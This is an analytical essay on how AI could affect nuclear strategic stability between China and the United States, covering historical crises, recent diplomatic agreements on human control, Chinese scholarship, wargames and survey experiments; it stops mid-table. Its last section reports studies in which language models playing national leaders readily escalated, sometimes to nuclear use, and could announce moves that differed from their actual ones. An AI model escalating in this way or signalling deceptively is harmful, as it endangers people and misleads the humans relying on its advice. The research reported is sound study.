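During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, an AI system built to stop the Soviet missiles from becoming operational would probably have recommended air strikes. One built to minimize the chance of nuclear war might have recommended a naval quarantine, but it would have had to predict how Soviet commanders would react, with almost no examples to learn from. The case is good evidence for Kennedy's judgement but weaker evidence for human judgement in general, because most of his advisers wanted air strikes.

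Better sensors might not have helped Kennedy much. US officials didn't know how many Soviet nuclear weapons were already in Cuba, and finding them could have made air strikes look either too dangerous or more urgent. Faster communication would probably have helped more. Xiao and colleagues note that one critical message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took almost twelve hours to receive and decode.

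Better sensing would have made the biggest difference in September 1983. The article acknowledges that the sensors weren't "smart" enough to recognize reflected sunlight. A modern system trained on such reflections might never have raised the alarm, although *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Chatham House, 2025) notes that AI can also produce false alarms.

Engineers could also have programmed Petrov's reasoning. Suppose a real attack and a sensor fault are equally likely, one real attack in 100 would begin with about five missiles, and half of all faults would show about that many. A warning of about five missiles then lowers the chance that the attack is real from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent. But the engineers would have had to think of this beforehand, whereas Petrov worked it out during the alarm. An enemy who knew the rule might begin with a few missiles aimed at the leadership.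 The article suggests that another officer, or an AI system, might have suspected such an attack.

During Able Archer, better sensors would have helped Moscow because they might have shown that the NATO warheads were fake. American intelligence had already correctly detected real Soviet warheads, so better sensors would not have helped Washington. Perroots contributed by understanding why the Soviet warheads were there. A system built to match the other side's readiness would probably have recommended an alert, and more accurate data would have increased its confidence in that recommendation.

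The article acknowledges that very good AI might also have recommended restraint, perhaps more reliably than some people. The three cases can't show whether people more often show restraint or fail to, because researchers can study only the nuclear crises that people survived. The cases do support giving someone the authority to reject the standard response and enough information to know when to do so.

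The author also concludes from the Cuban case that a ban on AI starting a nuclear war should cover conventional strikes on nuclear weapons. This is the article's most useful recommendation, and it doesn't depend on guessing what a machine would have done. Conventional strikes on the missiles in Cuba could have led to nuclear war whether a person or a computer ordered them.

### What Biden and Xi agreed

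In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Brookings, the Track II dialogue had laid the groundwork for this over five years. That is plausible, since the participants had already agreed that human control over nuclear decisions was important. But Brookings helps run the dialogue, and others were proposing the same principle. The United States had already made a broader promise in 2022, so any influence the dialogue had was probably greater in Beijing.

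Participants don't all describe the agreement the same way. Kahl and Xiao refer to human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sun, in the 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues, writes more broadly of keeping nuclear weapons "always under human control". The difference matters for a weapon such as Russia's underwater drone Poseidon, which might steer itself for days after a person had decided to launch it. Such a weapon would satisfy a rule that humans must make the decision to use it, but arguably not a rule that it must always remain under human control.

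Even a strict rule about the decision to use nuclear weapons covers only a small part of what a nuclear command system does. Shanahan lists five functions of these systems, and the table compares those functions and conventional operations with the 2024 agreement. The examples and the last column are inferences from the agreement's wording.

| Function | Possible use of AI | Does the 2024 agreement cover it? |
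|---|---|---|
| Force management | Predicting when missile parts will fail | No |
| Planning | Suggesting targets for war plans | No |
| Situation monitoring | Deciding whether a sensor reading is an attack | No |
| Decision-making | Recommending or choosing a nuclear response | It covers the choice but not the advice |
| Force direction | Carrying out a launch order | Not clearly, once a human has decided |
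| Conventional operations | Finding and attacking missile launchers | No |

Few people in either government are known to want an automated launch, and the uses of AI that the agreement leaves out are more likely. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons distracts from more realistic threats.

The Arms Control Association wants military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, with independent audits. Audits would be hard to negotiate, but even a short public list of uses would reveal more than the 2024 agreement does.

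Sun considers a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic, partly because some uses might be beneficial. He suggests persuading other nuclear powers to adopt the principle and extending it to other strategic systems, though he does not specify which ones. He would also break nuclear operations into steps and look for the risks in each. That seems better than a total ban, since software that predicts when a part will wear out needs different rules from software that reports an incoming attack.

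### Official talks in 2026

The two governments have met much less often than the experts have. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) reports that they then went more than two years without another official AI dialogue.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

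At a White House summit later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round planned for November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the two governments also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release.

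Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If both governments accept this, it would go well beyond the 2024 agreement because it would cover conventional operations. For example, an AI system could not order a major attack on missile launchers.

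Bessent's account warrants caution. He referred once to "any military decisions" and elsewhere only to "major" actions, and a human can be "involved" without being in control. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that AI should always remain under human control, but its account of his remarks does not mention military decisions. According to the Romanian article *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions.

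Even the name of the technology is unsettled. Bessent uses Trump's term "super intelligence", which usually means AI far more capable than people. He seems to mean AI in general, but read literally, the agreement would not cover the targeting software militaries have now.

The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for a "relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The phrase is closer to the broadest definition of strategic stability, peaceful and harmonious relations, than to the narrower one, the absence of reasons to strike first. Xi discussed trade, drugs and online fraud at the same meeting, and a plan could succeed on all of those without making either country's nuclear forces less vulnerable.

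Holding the AI talks as part of trade negotiations also exposes them to trade disputes. Sun suggested in May that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected.

The incident channel may be the most practical result so far. In the 2026 report by Xiao and colleagues, Qi Haotian of Peking University suggests limiting such a channel to finding out whether an AI-related problem is real, faked or spreading. Each side would quickly report when the problem occurred, what it affected, how confident it was about the cause and what it had done to contain it, and the two sides could settle blame later. This might help if hackers took over a drone or faulty software spread between networks, provided the two sides had at least a few minutes to talk. They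 would also need to confirm who was calling, because someone could fake a message on the channel. Kahl's proposal for agreed checks on official text and voice messages would address that.

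## Chinese scholars on AI and strategic stability

Xi and Trump have agreed to build a "relationship of strategic stability", but Chinese experts define the term in two ways. A Chinese technical expert in Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* describes them as a holistic school and a reductionist school.

The holistic school, represented by Men Honghua of Tongji University, treats strategic stability as the overall stability of relations between countries, with nuclear weapons as only one factor. This view is influential among Chinese international relations scholars and people who work in foreign policy. The reductionist school, which includes technical experts and military scholars such as Lu Yin, defines strategic stability much as SIPRI's 2020 study does, as a situation with little incentive to launch nuclear attacks or engage in arms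 races. Its members have less academic influence but often take part in nuclear dialogues.

Both schools would call software destabilizing if it helped the United States find Chinese missile launchers, but they would disagree about many other uses of AI. For example, widespread deepfakes that made Chinese and Americans more hostile to each other would damage stability under the holistic definition, but under the reductionist definition they would do so only if they made a nuclear attack or an arms build-up more likely.

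The holistic view also affects negotiations. Brookings notes that nuclear dialogues involving Chinese experts often include general topics, possibly because this school thinks nuclear issues can't be solved by discussing nuclear weapons alone. Xiao similarly argues that China and the United States must first rebuild some trust. The drawback is that an agreement on AI in early warning, for example, might have to wait until relations improve, when it would be less urgent.

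### Cai's five effects

Cai's essay *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence* appeared in 2019 in the East Asian volume that Saalman edited for SIPRI. She argues that the nuclear stability of the Cold War has developed into a broader "complex strategic stability", which covers the overall relations of many states. China and Russia expressed a similar view in June 2016, when they said in a joint statement that a purely military concept of strategic stability no longer reflected how broad strategic issues had become.

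Cai also describes a narrow sense of the term that differs from the reductionists' definition. It requires two sides to have roughly equal strategic forces and not to seek a lasting advantage. China and the United States have never been stable by that standard, because the American arsenal has always been much larger. They could be stable under the reductionists' definition, as long as each could retaliate.

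Cai argues that AI can affect stability because power is shifting between states and the ties that restrain them are fragile. She adds that governments tend to see technology as a direct route to power, and that they panic at the thought of a rival overtaking them. She describes five effects and concludes that the impact "may be negative in most cases".

| Effect of AI | How it could strengthen stability | How it could weaken stability |
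|---|---|---|
| On nuclear forces | Better surveillance builds mutual confidence, and better warning prevents mistaken launches | Tracking and missile defence threaten retaliation, and hacking or faults could cause a launch |
| On conventional forces | Each side can see more of what the other is doing | Advanced states can attack at less risk, and weaker ones turn to asymmetric warfare |
| On national strength | Latecomers can catch up faster | The leading country may take all the gains |
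| On behavior | None given | Force becomes easier to use, and rivals misread each other's intentions |
| On psychology | None given | Fear of falling behind leads to arms races and suspicion |

Cai takes much of her discussion of nuclear weapons from other people. Her list of nuclear applications draws on presentations by two other participants in SIPRI's Beijing workshop, and her main examples, tracking missiles and advising leaders, come from Geist and Lohn. She sometimes overstates their findings. For example, she cites them for the claim that AI is "likely" to break down the nuclear balance by 2040, which they presented as a possibility.

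SIPRI's 2020 study counts AI that protects nuclear forces as stabilizing. In her list, Cai instead associates protection systems with conventional attacks on those forces and a higher risk of a strike on the leadership, but she doesn't explain how protection would cause either.

Cai's own contribution is stronger on which states gain and which lose. She expects AI tracking to matter more to China and Russia, because both rely mainly on mobile long-range missiles, though she calls the necessary target recognition "extremely difficult". She also suggests that deep learning might reveal a rival's intentions. The state with better AI could then judge how likely its rival was to retaliate and how much damage the retaliation would do, which would give it more freedom to act. Later SIPRI researchers think AI is bad at inferring intentions. If they are right, the danger is that a government will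 wrongly believe its software can do this.

Cai only partly shares the view, common in Saalman's volume, that AI is an equalizer for weaker states. She thinks a technologically advanced, medium-sized country might gain the most from autonomous cyberweapons. But she also expects that armed forces without AI will find it harder to use tactics to make up for their weakness.

Cai is more hopeful about the civilian economy. When Britain launched the First Opium War in 1839, China was still an agricultural society, decades or even centuries behind Britain. Developing countries can now match advances such as smartphones and cashless payment within a year or two. Cai thinks this faster catch-up favors a multipolar world and so improves strategic stability. CNAS reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about nuclear forces, where it considers three major powers more volatile than two. Cai's argument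 depends on technology continuing to spread, and the United States has since restricted Chinese access to advanced chips.

Cai writes that part of the psychological effect is states' fear of having to live under AI rules that the leading powers wrote without them. The other frameworks mostly leave it out. This fear may help explain why China is so active in proposing AI rules while its own technology is still catching up.

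Cai's framework is so broad that it is hard to prove wrong. Her tables include AI's effects on productivity and public services, but she offers no way to weigh a gain there against a greater risk of losing missiles. Her judgement that most effects are negative is therefore an impression, though many narrower studies reach the same conclusion.

She proposes in general terms that states study the weaknesses of AI systems together, set up a crisis channel and plan how to respond to errors in machine learning. She also proposes joint mechanisms to stop the illegal spread of AI, regulate its military use and prevent excessive dependence on it. Above all, she wants the major powers to build trust, but she doesn't explain how they would start.

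### Why a small arsenal changes the verdict

The reductionists' argument is easier to test because it starts from the number of weapons that could survive an attack. According to Brookings, China wanted only a limited retaliatory force, and for a long time kept a very small one. A simple calculation, not from the Chinese sources, shows why better tracking and missile defence affect such a force more than a large one. Suppose one country has 1,000 warheads and another has 100. A first strike on either country destroys 60 per cent of its warheads, or 85 per cent if the attacker has better tracking software. The attacker's missile defence can then stop up to 20 of the remaining warheads. Without better tracking, at least 380 of the larger country's warheads and 20 of the smaller country's would get through. Better tracking would reduce those minimums to 130 and zero.

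| | Large arsenal | Small arsenal |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads before the attack | 1,000 | 100 |
| Survive an attack with poor tracking | 400 | 40 |
| Get past missile defence | 380 | 20 |
| Survive an attack with good tracking | 150 | 15 |
| Get past missile defence | 130 | 0 |

Better tracking reduces the large arsenal's retaliation by about two-thirds, which still leaves enough to destroy the attacker's main cities. The small arsenal loses all of its ability to retaliate. Neither the tracking nor the missile defence has to be perfect, because each makes the other more effective.

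AI could also improve missile defence. Jiang (2026) points out in *What is nuclear order?* that it can help interceptors tell warheads from decoys. If a small arsenal has 15 surviving warheads, each travelling with nine decoys, and the defence can't tell them apart, 20 successful interceptions will stop about two warheads on average and let about 13 through. With software that recognizes every decoy, the same 20 interceptions are enough to stop all 15 warheads.

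Chinese security experts are more alarmed by American missile defence than by any other development, according to Brookings. For years, Washington said its homeland defence was not directed at China. Guo Xiaobing, of a Chinese international relations institute, argues that the Trump administration's planned Golden Dome is the first strategic missile defence the United States has publicly aimed at peer or near-peer competitors.

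China has few missile submarines, though Horowitz and colleagues found its mobile missiles somewhat reassuring. Chinese experts see the United States as trying to counter both at once. Brookings describes stronger American detection of Chinese submarines in the South China Sea and the Pacific, and attempts to monitor mobile missiles from space.

### What the promise not to strike first adds

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. A country that keeps such a promise must be able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, so it depends heavily on forces that can survive one. It can't make up for vulnerable missiles by threatening to fire them early.

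China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first also makes conventional strikes more troubling. If American conventional missiles guided by AI destroyed Chinese nuclear launchers, a literal reading of the promise would forbid a nuclear response, because the United States would not have used a nuclear weapon. China would have to accept the loss of its deterrent or break its promise. Saalman thinks China's interest in swarms of unmanned craft reflects a fear that fast, precise American weapons could destroy its command systems and even its arsenal.

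In other ways, a no-first-use promise makes AI less dangerous. Jiang (2025), in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, reports that some Chinese experts think the policy makes nuclear command much simpler and relieves time pressure. A government that plans to retaliate only after an attack doesn't need software to help it decide within minutes, and it can wait to find out whether a warning was false.

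Waiting to retaliate works only if enough weapons survive an attack, a condition that Jiang also attaches to nuclear deterrence in general. If China came to doubt that enough would survive, it might launch as soon as it detected incoming missiles. It could still claim that it had not struck first, but its leaders would face the same time pressure as those in Washington and Moscow. Foreign governments also cannot verify China's promise not to strike first, so American planners are unlikely to rely on it.

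AI's effect on strategic stability depends as much on American policy as on the technology. Brookings describes an American debate between people who treat China's ability to retaliate as a "fact of life" and people who want to reduce it. The second group fears that if the United States accepted its vulnerability, China would feel safe enough to use conventional forces more aggressively. If Washington stopped trying to limit the damage China could do, the two countries could be stable despite their unequal arsenals. Better AI surveillance would then be less alarming, provided China believed the policy would last.

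The argument based on China's small arsenal is also weakening. Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026) describes the arsenal as rapidly expanding. The Brookings article calls this growth stabilizing because it helps China retaliate, and says that American experts object partly because they are used to superiority. But the reductionists' definition also includes incentives to race. If the growth of China's arsenal leads the United States to add warheads and Russia to respond, it can strengthen China's second strike while weakening arms race stability.

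### Ding, Jiang and Lu on the dangers of military AI

*The Impact of the U.S. AI Militarization on China-U.S. Strategic Stability* (Ding and Jiang, 2025) assesses how American military AI affects crisis stability and arms race stability. Ding Yi, of the Shanghai University of Political Science and Law, and Jiang Tianjiao, of Fudan University, argue that the United States is extending AI from conventional to nuclear weapons to keep its military superiority. They say this could provoke pre-emptive nuclear strikes in a crisis. Over the longer term, they say, it could lead to an AI arms race, make the technology harder to control and make military capabilities more opaque.

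Yuan, citing the article, explains how American AI might upset the nuclear balance. AI-enabled surveillance could reveal Chinese launch facilities on land and at sea and expose them to precise long-range conventional or nuclear strikes. Better warning would also improve American missile defence. In the table above, the same combination of strikes and missile defence removes the small arsenal's retaliation.

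Ding and Jiang recommend international rules and more cooperation with the United States, but they also want China to strengthen its capabilities for "intelligence warfare", which seems to mean warfare with AI. CNAS similarly treats China's military progress in AI as a risk while recommending that the United States stay ahead. Each side regards its own AI as defensive, and neither report explains how the other government could be sure of that.

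In his own papers, Jiang focuses more on entanglement and extends the idea to space and cyberspace. Commercial satellites are his main example. Starlink, the American satellite internet network, plans to launch about 40,000 satellites, while China has fewer than 1,000 in orbit. Jiang fears that in a crisis, the United States could quickly put Starlink to military use, perhaps even equipping it with interceptors or jammers. He also points out that satellite internet has linked space and cyberspace, so a cyberattack on satellites or ground stations could compromise nuclear command systems.

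AI can process the flood of information in a crisis, but it is also a target for data poisoning, which adds to the confusion. Most of the dangers in Jiang's space examples would exist without AI, though, and he acknowledges that there is too little unclassified technical analysis of how AI makes them worse.

Jiang proposes that China and the United States promise not to attack AI inside each other's nuclear command systems, including by poisoning data. The promise Kahl proposes instead restricts the use of AI as a weapon. Neither would prohibit a hacker from using software without AI to disable a command link that doesn't use AI.

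Jiang would also ban nuclear weapons on unmanned platforms, starting with disputed areas such as the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea. Horowitz and Scharre recommend something similar for the United States. A regional start seems realistic, but a global ban would be harder because Russia would have to give up Poseidon. Jiang also suggests that China talk to Pakistan about these risks and that the United States talk to India, because each has better access to that government.

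Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, puts more emphasis on the weaknesses of AI itself. Yuan cites him and another Chinese author for four risks of using AI in nuclear command. AI can make errors that nobody can predict or explain, and it can leave leaders too little time to avoid a miscalculation. Leaders may also escalate by mistake if someone has compromised the data analysis they rely on. The fourth risk comes from autonomous weapons.

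Most of this list applies to any country that uses AI, including China, whereas Ding and Jiang's argument is about American surveillance. In *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), a podcast from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Lu joined a discussion of whether AI will strengthen stability by making military operations more transparent or weaken it by leaving less time for decisions.

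### Chinese skeptics

Some Chinese authors doubt that AI will have much effect on nuclear stability. *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (Su and Yuan, 2023) collected Chinese-language publications on the subject and found their authors divided.

The pessimists argue that AI could let advanced countries find and destroy hidden launchers with conventional weapons. One author warns that mutual vulnerability could end, leaving only one side sure of destroying the other. Another says that weakening the credibility of retaliation is enough to undermine stability, even if AI doesn't make a disarming strike possible. Leaders would then feel more pressure to strike first, or would build more dangerous weapons and deploy unsafe AI. According to one article, a country losing a conventional war against an enemy with better AI might turn to tactical nuclear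 weapons.

The skeptics reply that AI will mainly change conventional war. They accept that AI can in theory improve surveillance, but point to limits in the data and its analysis. Even with better surveillance, they expect the nuclear weapons of the United States, Russia and China to survive an attack and get past missile defences. If the skeptics are right, no major power gains a reason to strike first.

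The skeptics directly challenge the claim that American AI threatens China's deterrent. Their case seems stronger on whether China's nuclear forces would survive an attack than on missile defence, because many mobile launchers are difficult to track at once. They were writing before the United States announced Golden Dome. If that system works against even a few dozen warheads, a small surviving force might no longer get through. But the announcement doesn't show that the system will work, so the skeptics' conclusion may still prove right.

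Both positions are also politically useful. Saying that Chinese missiles would survive an attack helps deter one, while saying that American AI endangers them helps justify building more. Both may still be sincere, but neither comes with published figures on how many Chinese weapons would survive.

By 2026, Yuan saw more agreement among Chinese analysts, who appeared to think that military AI would affect conventional weapons more than nuclear ones. They were generally confident that overall stability could survive. They reasoned that nuclear-armed states protect their forces by hardening them, hiding them and having more than one kind. But Yuan also reported Chinese fears that AI-enabled surveillance and conventional weapons could be used to destroy mobile launchers.

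These views are only partly compatible, because conventional weapons can also threaten nuclear forces. The analysts' confidence must therefore depend on those forces being hidden and hardened.

Agreement between Chinese and Western authors is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because they have often read the same studies. Cai relies on Geist and Lohn, while Yuan uses the same three factors as CNAS and cites its report. Su and Yuan quote two Chinese military analysts who follow an article by James Johnson. The points on which the Chinese authors depart from these studies, such as the weight they give to missile defence, are better evidence of a distinct Chinese assessment.

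### The government's white paper

The Chinese government set out its own position in a white paper on arms control, disarmament and non-proliferation, published on 27 November 2025. According to Jiang, this was the first such paper with a chapter on security in outer space, cyberspace and AI. The paper says that better missile defence and the military use of these technologies are bringing new shocks to global strategic stability.

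The scholars classify particular uses of AI, but the government mostly objects to how certain countries behave. Jiang explains that Beijing believes those countries' unilateralism, not the technology itself, makes the world less safe. By that reasoning, the same surveillance software could be acceptable when China uses it and destabilizing when the United States does. The white paper is therefore a poor guide to which applications China would be willing to give up.

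According to Yuan, the white paper also calls for human control of relevant weapons systems to prevent "unauthorized actions". Jiang similarly wants nuclear weapons kept under human control, so that national leaders retain absolute control and no other people or machines can make unauthorized decisions.

Western governments also want to prevent unauthorized launches, but Western arguments for human control often emphasize that a person like Stanislav Petrov may doubt a warning. The two purposes can conflict. A system that carried a leader's order directly to the missiles would protect the leader's authority but remove officers who might notice a mistake. If Chinese and American officials try to define human control together, they will need to settle which of these purposes it serves.

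Chinese scholars are often more specific than the government. Su and Yuan found that policy experts, academics and some military officers generally agree that AI should only assist in strategic command and that humans should make the final decision. The 2021 government position paper they examined required human control of "relevant weapon systems" without mentioning nuclear ones. Xi's 2024 agreement with Biden did cover nuclear weapons, but only the decision to use them.

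Yuan describes Beijing's overall position as ambivalent. China proposes agreements against using AI-enabled weapons to attack other countries' strategic assets, which would address its main fear about its own missiles. But it has declined to be bound by declarations from the international summits on responsible military AI. The United States also didn't join the February 2026 declaration, so it can't easily criticize China for this.

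### What outsiders can't see

Very little is publicly known about how far China has put AI into its own nuclear forces. Yuan found scant information about AI in Chinese nuclear command and no detailed public discussion of it by Chinese analysts, who write much more about American and Russian systems. The Brookings article describes a similar habit among experts on both sides, who are very sensitive to changes in the other country's technology and less so to changes in their own.

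Chinese publications discuss what AI could do for nuclear forces in general. An author whom Su and Yuan quote lists better intelligence analysis and decision support, improved command systems, and launchers with more autonomy. According to another passage in their collection, such launchers are technically achievable, and the main obstacles are reliability, legal and moral objections, and the military's lack of trust. These passages show that Chinese specialists have thought about more autonomous launchers, but they aren't evidence that China is building one.

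Outsiders can see somewhat more of China's conventional forces. Yuan quotes an American study's claim that China has placed advanced sensors in the oceans and in space, and hopes eventually to track American submarines around the world. If that is right, China is pursuing the kind of capability that its own scholars call destabilizing when the United States has it. The destabilizing effect would be smaller, because the United States has more submarines and a larger arsenal, but American planners would still have to take it into account.

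Chinese scholars may not know much more than foreigners do about military uses of AI. Jiang writes that academics have a limited understanding of how far different countries have applied AI in their militaries. Even a frank conversation between experts might therefore reveal little about Chinese warning or command systems, and only officials could provide that information.

Secrecy about AI could protect China much as secrecy about the number of its missiles once did, by leaving an attacker unsure how quickly China would detect a strike or whether its command system would survive. But Ding and Jiang count opacity among the dangers of American military AI, and the same objection applies to China's. American officials who can't tell what Chinese software does may assume the worst, as Russian analysts once did about American efforts to find Russian missiles.

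## Experiments that bear on the frameworks

In *Algorithmic Stability*, Benjamin Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, complain that hypotheses about AI and escalation "have not been tested". Earlier authors had relied on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames, and in the team's view they often ignored the possibility that better information would calm a crisis. The team ran its own test in early 2023. Since then, researchers have also surveyed British members of parliament about automated nuclear threats and had language models play through simulated nuclear crises.

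### Not knowing what a rival's AI can do

CSIS recruited 29 people with at least ten years' experience in national security. Each played Green State, a nuclear power whose treaty ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. The organizers invented the countries so that players would rely less on their opinions of China or the United States. The players did not know that Purple's moves were scripted and that it would escalate whatever they did.

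The organizers randomly assigned players to two groups and gave both the same briefing, except for the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI. One group learned how Purple's AI compared with Green's. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how far its government and armed forces relied on it.

In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options, which ranged in severity from 1 to 6. In the second, Purple fired 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange State. Half got through, and the attack killed four Green military advisers. In the third, Purple attacked Green's own satellites, early-warning radars and bomber bases with conventional weapons and threatened to use nuclear weapons. This is close to the entanglement scenario that worries Acton and SIPRI. In the last two rounds, players chose a military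 response, picked a part of Purple's command network to attack and rated the risk of nuclear escalation.

The groups did not differ significantly in the kinds of response they chose at the start, how severe those responses were, which part of the network they attacked or how they rated the nuclear risk. The only significant difference came in the third round. Players who did not understand Purple's AI attacked more aggressively, though still with conventional weapons, and argued that they had to "escalate to de-escalate". Informed players made limited strikes, hoping to leave Purple a way out. There was a hint of the same pattern in the first round, when 60 per cent of the uninformed group's choices were of middling severity (level 3), against 36 per cent of the informed group's, apparently because the uninformed players wanted to probe Purple.

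The CSIS games can't support CSIS's conclusion that AI is as likely to stabilize as to destabilize, because both groups faced a rival with AI. Testing whether AI itself makes a crisis more dangerous would require a third group whose rival had no AI, which CSIS suggests for future work. The games do test Geist and Lohn's claim that uncertainty about a rival's AI is dangerous in itself, and the one significant result supports it.

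That support is weak because a study with about 14 players in a group is likely to miss all but very large effects. If 30 per cent of one group chose an aggressive response, about 80 per cent of the other would have to do the same for a standard test to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. The significant result could also be due to chance, because CSIS reports at least six comparisons. If each had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of getting at least one would be roughly one in four.

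The players' discussions may be more useful than the statistics. Some players in the uninformed group worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms working with old data and make its bad advice worse. Informed players wanted to slow Purple down by attacking the systems that support its decisions, but hesitated to hit its data centres, which often share sites with power and telephone networks that civilians need. The frameworks contain a good deal on why attacks on command networks might look like preparation for a nuclear strike, but much less on how such attacks would affect the enemy's software.

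### A wargame at machine speed

CSIS's players deliberated and then chose from a menu, so their games provide no evidence about decisions that machines make in seconds. RAND had already tried to study such decisions in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. In its scenario, China dominates the region, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance it, and everyone has AI and autonomous weapons. The war was conventional. In a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said the team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed would lead to escalation at machine speed.

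In one wargame, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation, which supports a claim that appears in nearly every framework. But this was a single game, with no slower version for comparison. In any wargame, someone also has to decide what happens when fast autonomous systems meet, so the outcome partly reflects what the designers expected. The result shows that the mechanism is plausible, but it can't be used to estimate how often such escalation would happen in a real conflict. The game also stopped short of nuclear weapons.

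Wong's team had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring. In the game, the conflict escalated until people died, and Wong recalled that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". China's seizure of an American drone in 2016 suggested that states may tolerate losing one, but fighting between machines can still lead to human deaths.

RAND's players also changed how much autonomy they gave their weapons to signal resolve. This is a poor signal because an opponent can't see a software setting. Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at interpreting signals, particularly signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

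### Threats backed by an automatic launcher

In theory, a leader who automates a threat can't back down, so the enemy has to. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether an automated threat would be more convincing to its targets.

The experiments began in September 2023 with 800 members of the British public, who read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the first version, Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces but doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Each respondent then read a second version, in which he threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses them. Half the respondents read that Putin would make the final decision, while the rest read that a computer would make it and that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. Respondents estimated the chance that Russia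 would carry out the threat and said whether they would support defying it.

In February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz repeated the experiment with about 1,060 people and milder wording. They dropped the sentence saying that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. In October 2024, they gave the milder version to 117 MPs, each of whom read both kinds of explicit threat. The table shows what automation added to an explicit nuclear threat.

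| Respondents | Nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | Willingness to defy it | Accidental nuclear use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | Seemed 12 percentage points more likely | Lower | Seemed 13 points more likely |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Seemed more likely | No significant change | Seemed more likely |
| 117 MPs | No significant change | Support for defiance about 9 points lower | No significant change |

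The public's results support the claim that automation adds credibility, but the MPs' results do not. MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5 per cent if Putin would decide and 39.1 per cent if the computer would. Yet they were somewhat more willing to give in when the computer would decide. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, or may have thought that an unprecedented threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

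Mentioning nuclear weapons had a more consistent effect than automating them. After the vague warning, 35 per cent of respondents in the first study thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon, compared with 56 per cent after an explicit threat. Support for defying Putin fell from 54 to 45 per cent. Explicit threats also increased public support for military spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. A government that makes such threats may therefore win a concession but face a better-armed opponent later, which is bad for arms race stability.

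The design favors automated threats in one respect, because intelligence agencies in the scenario vouch for the software. Horowitz and Scharre had argued that such threats are hard to make because outsiders cannot see the software. A real government would have to prove that its machine was on and that nobody could secretly switch it off. People answering a questionnaire also have nothing to lose by standing firm or giving in.

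Even so, the results add a motive to those in the frameworks, which mostly expect states to automate launch because they fear losing their ability to retaliate. A state could also automate to coerce others, as Putin does in the scenario. The case for doing so looks weak if the target's politicians find an automated threat no more credible than one under human control. It is less reassuring that the MPs saw no significant extra risk of an accident, since most analysts of automated launch worry about accidents.

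### Language models as national leaders

SIPRI's claim that AI advice could bias leaders towards action relies on a different kind of experiment, in which language models are the players. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested several models in simplified conflicts. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that earlier versions of ChatGPT and Claude, along with Meta's Llama-2, readily escalated and sometimes used nuclear weapons.

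In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, used newer models and a more elaborate game. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total.

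On every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could differ. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender through diplomatic and conventional moves to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the options, but Payne gave each a value for his analysis, such as 0 for returning to the starting position, 450 for the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Nuclear-level moves also carried a 5 to 15 per cent chance of an accident, which made the action one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

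The table shows how often each model reached the main nuclear thresholds, as a share of the games it played.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
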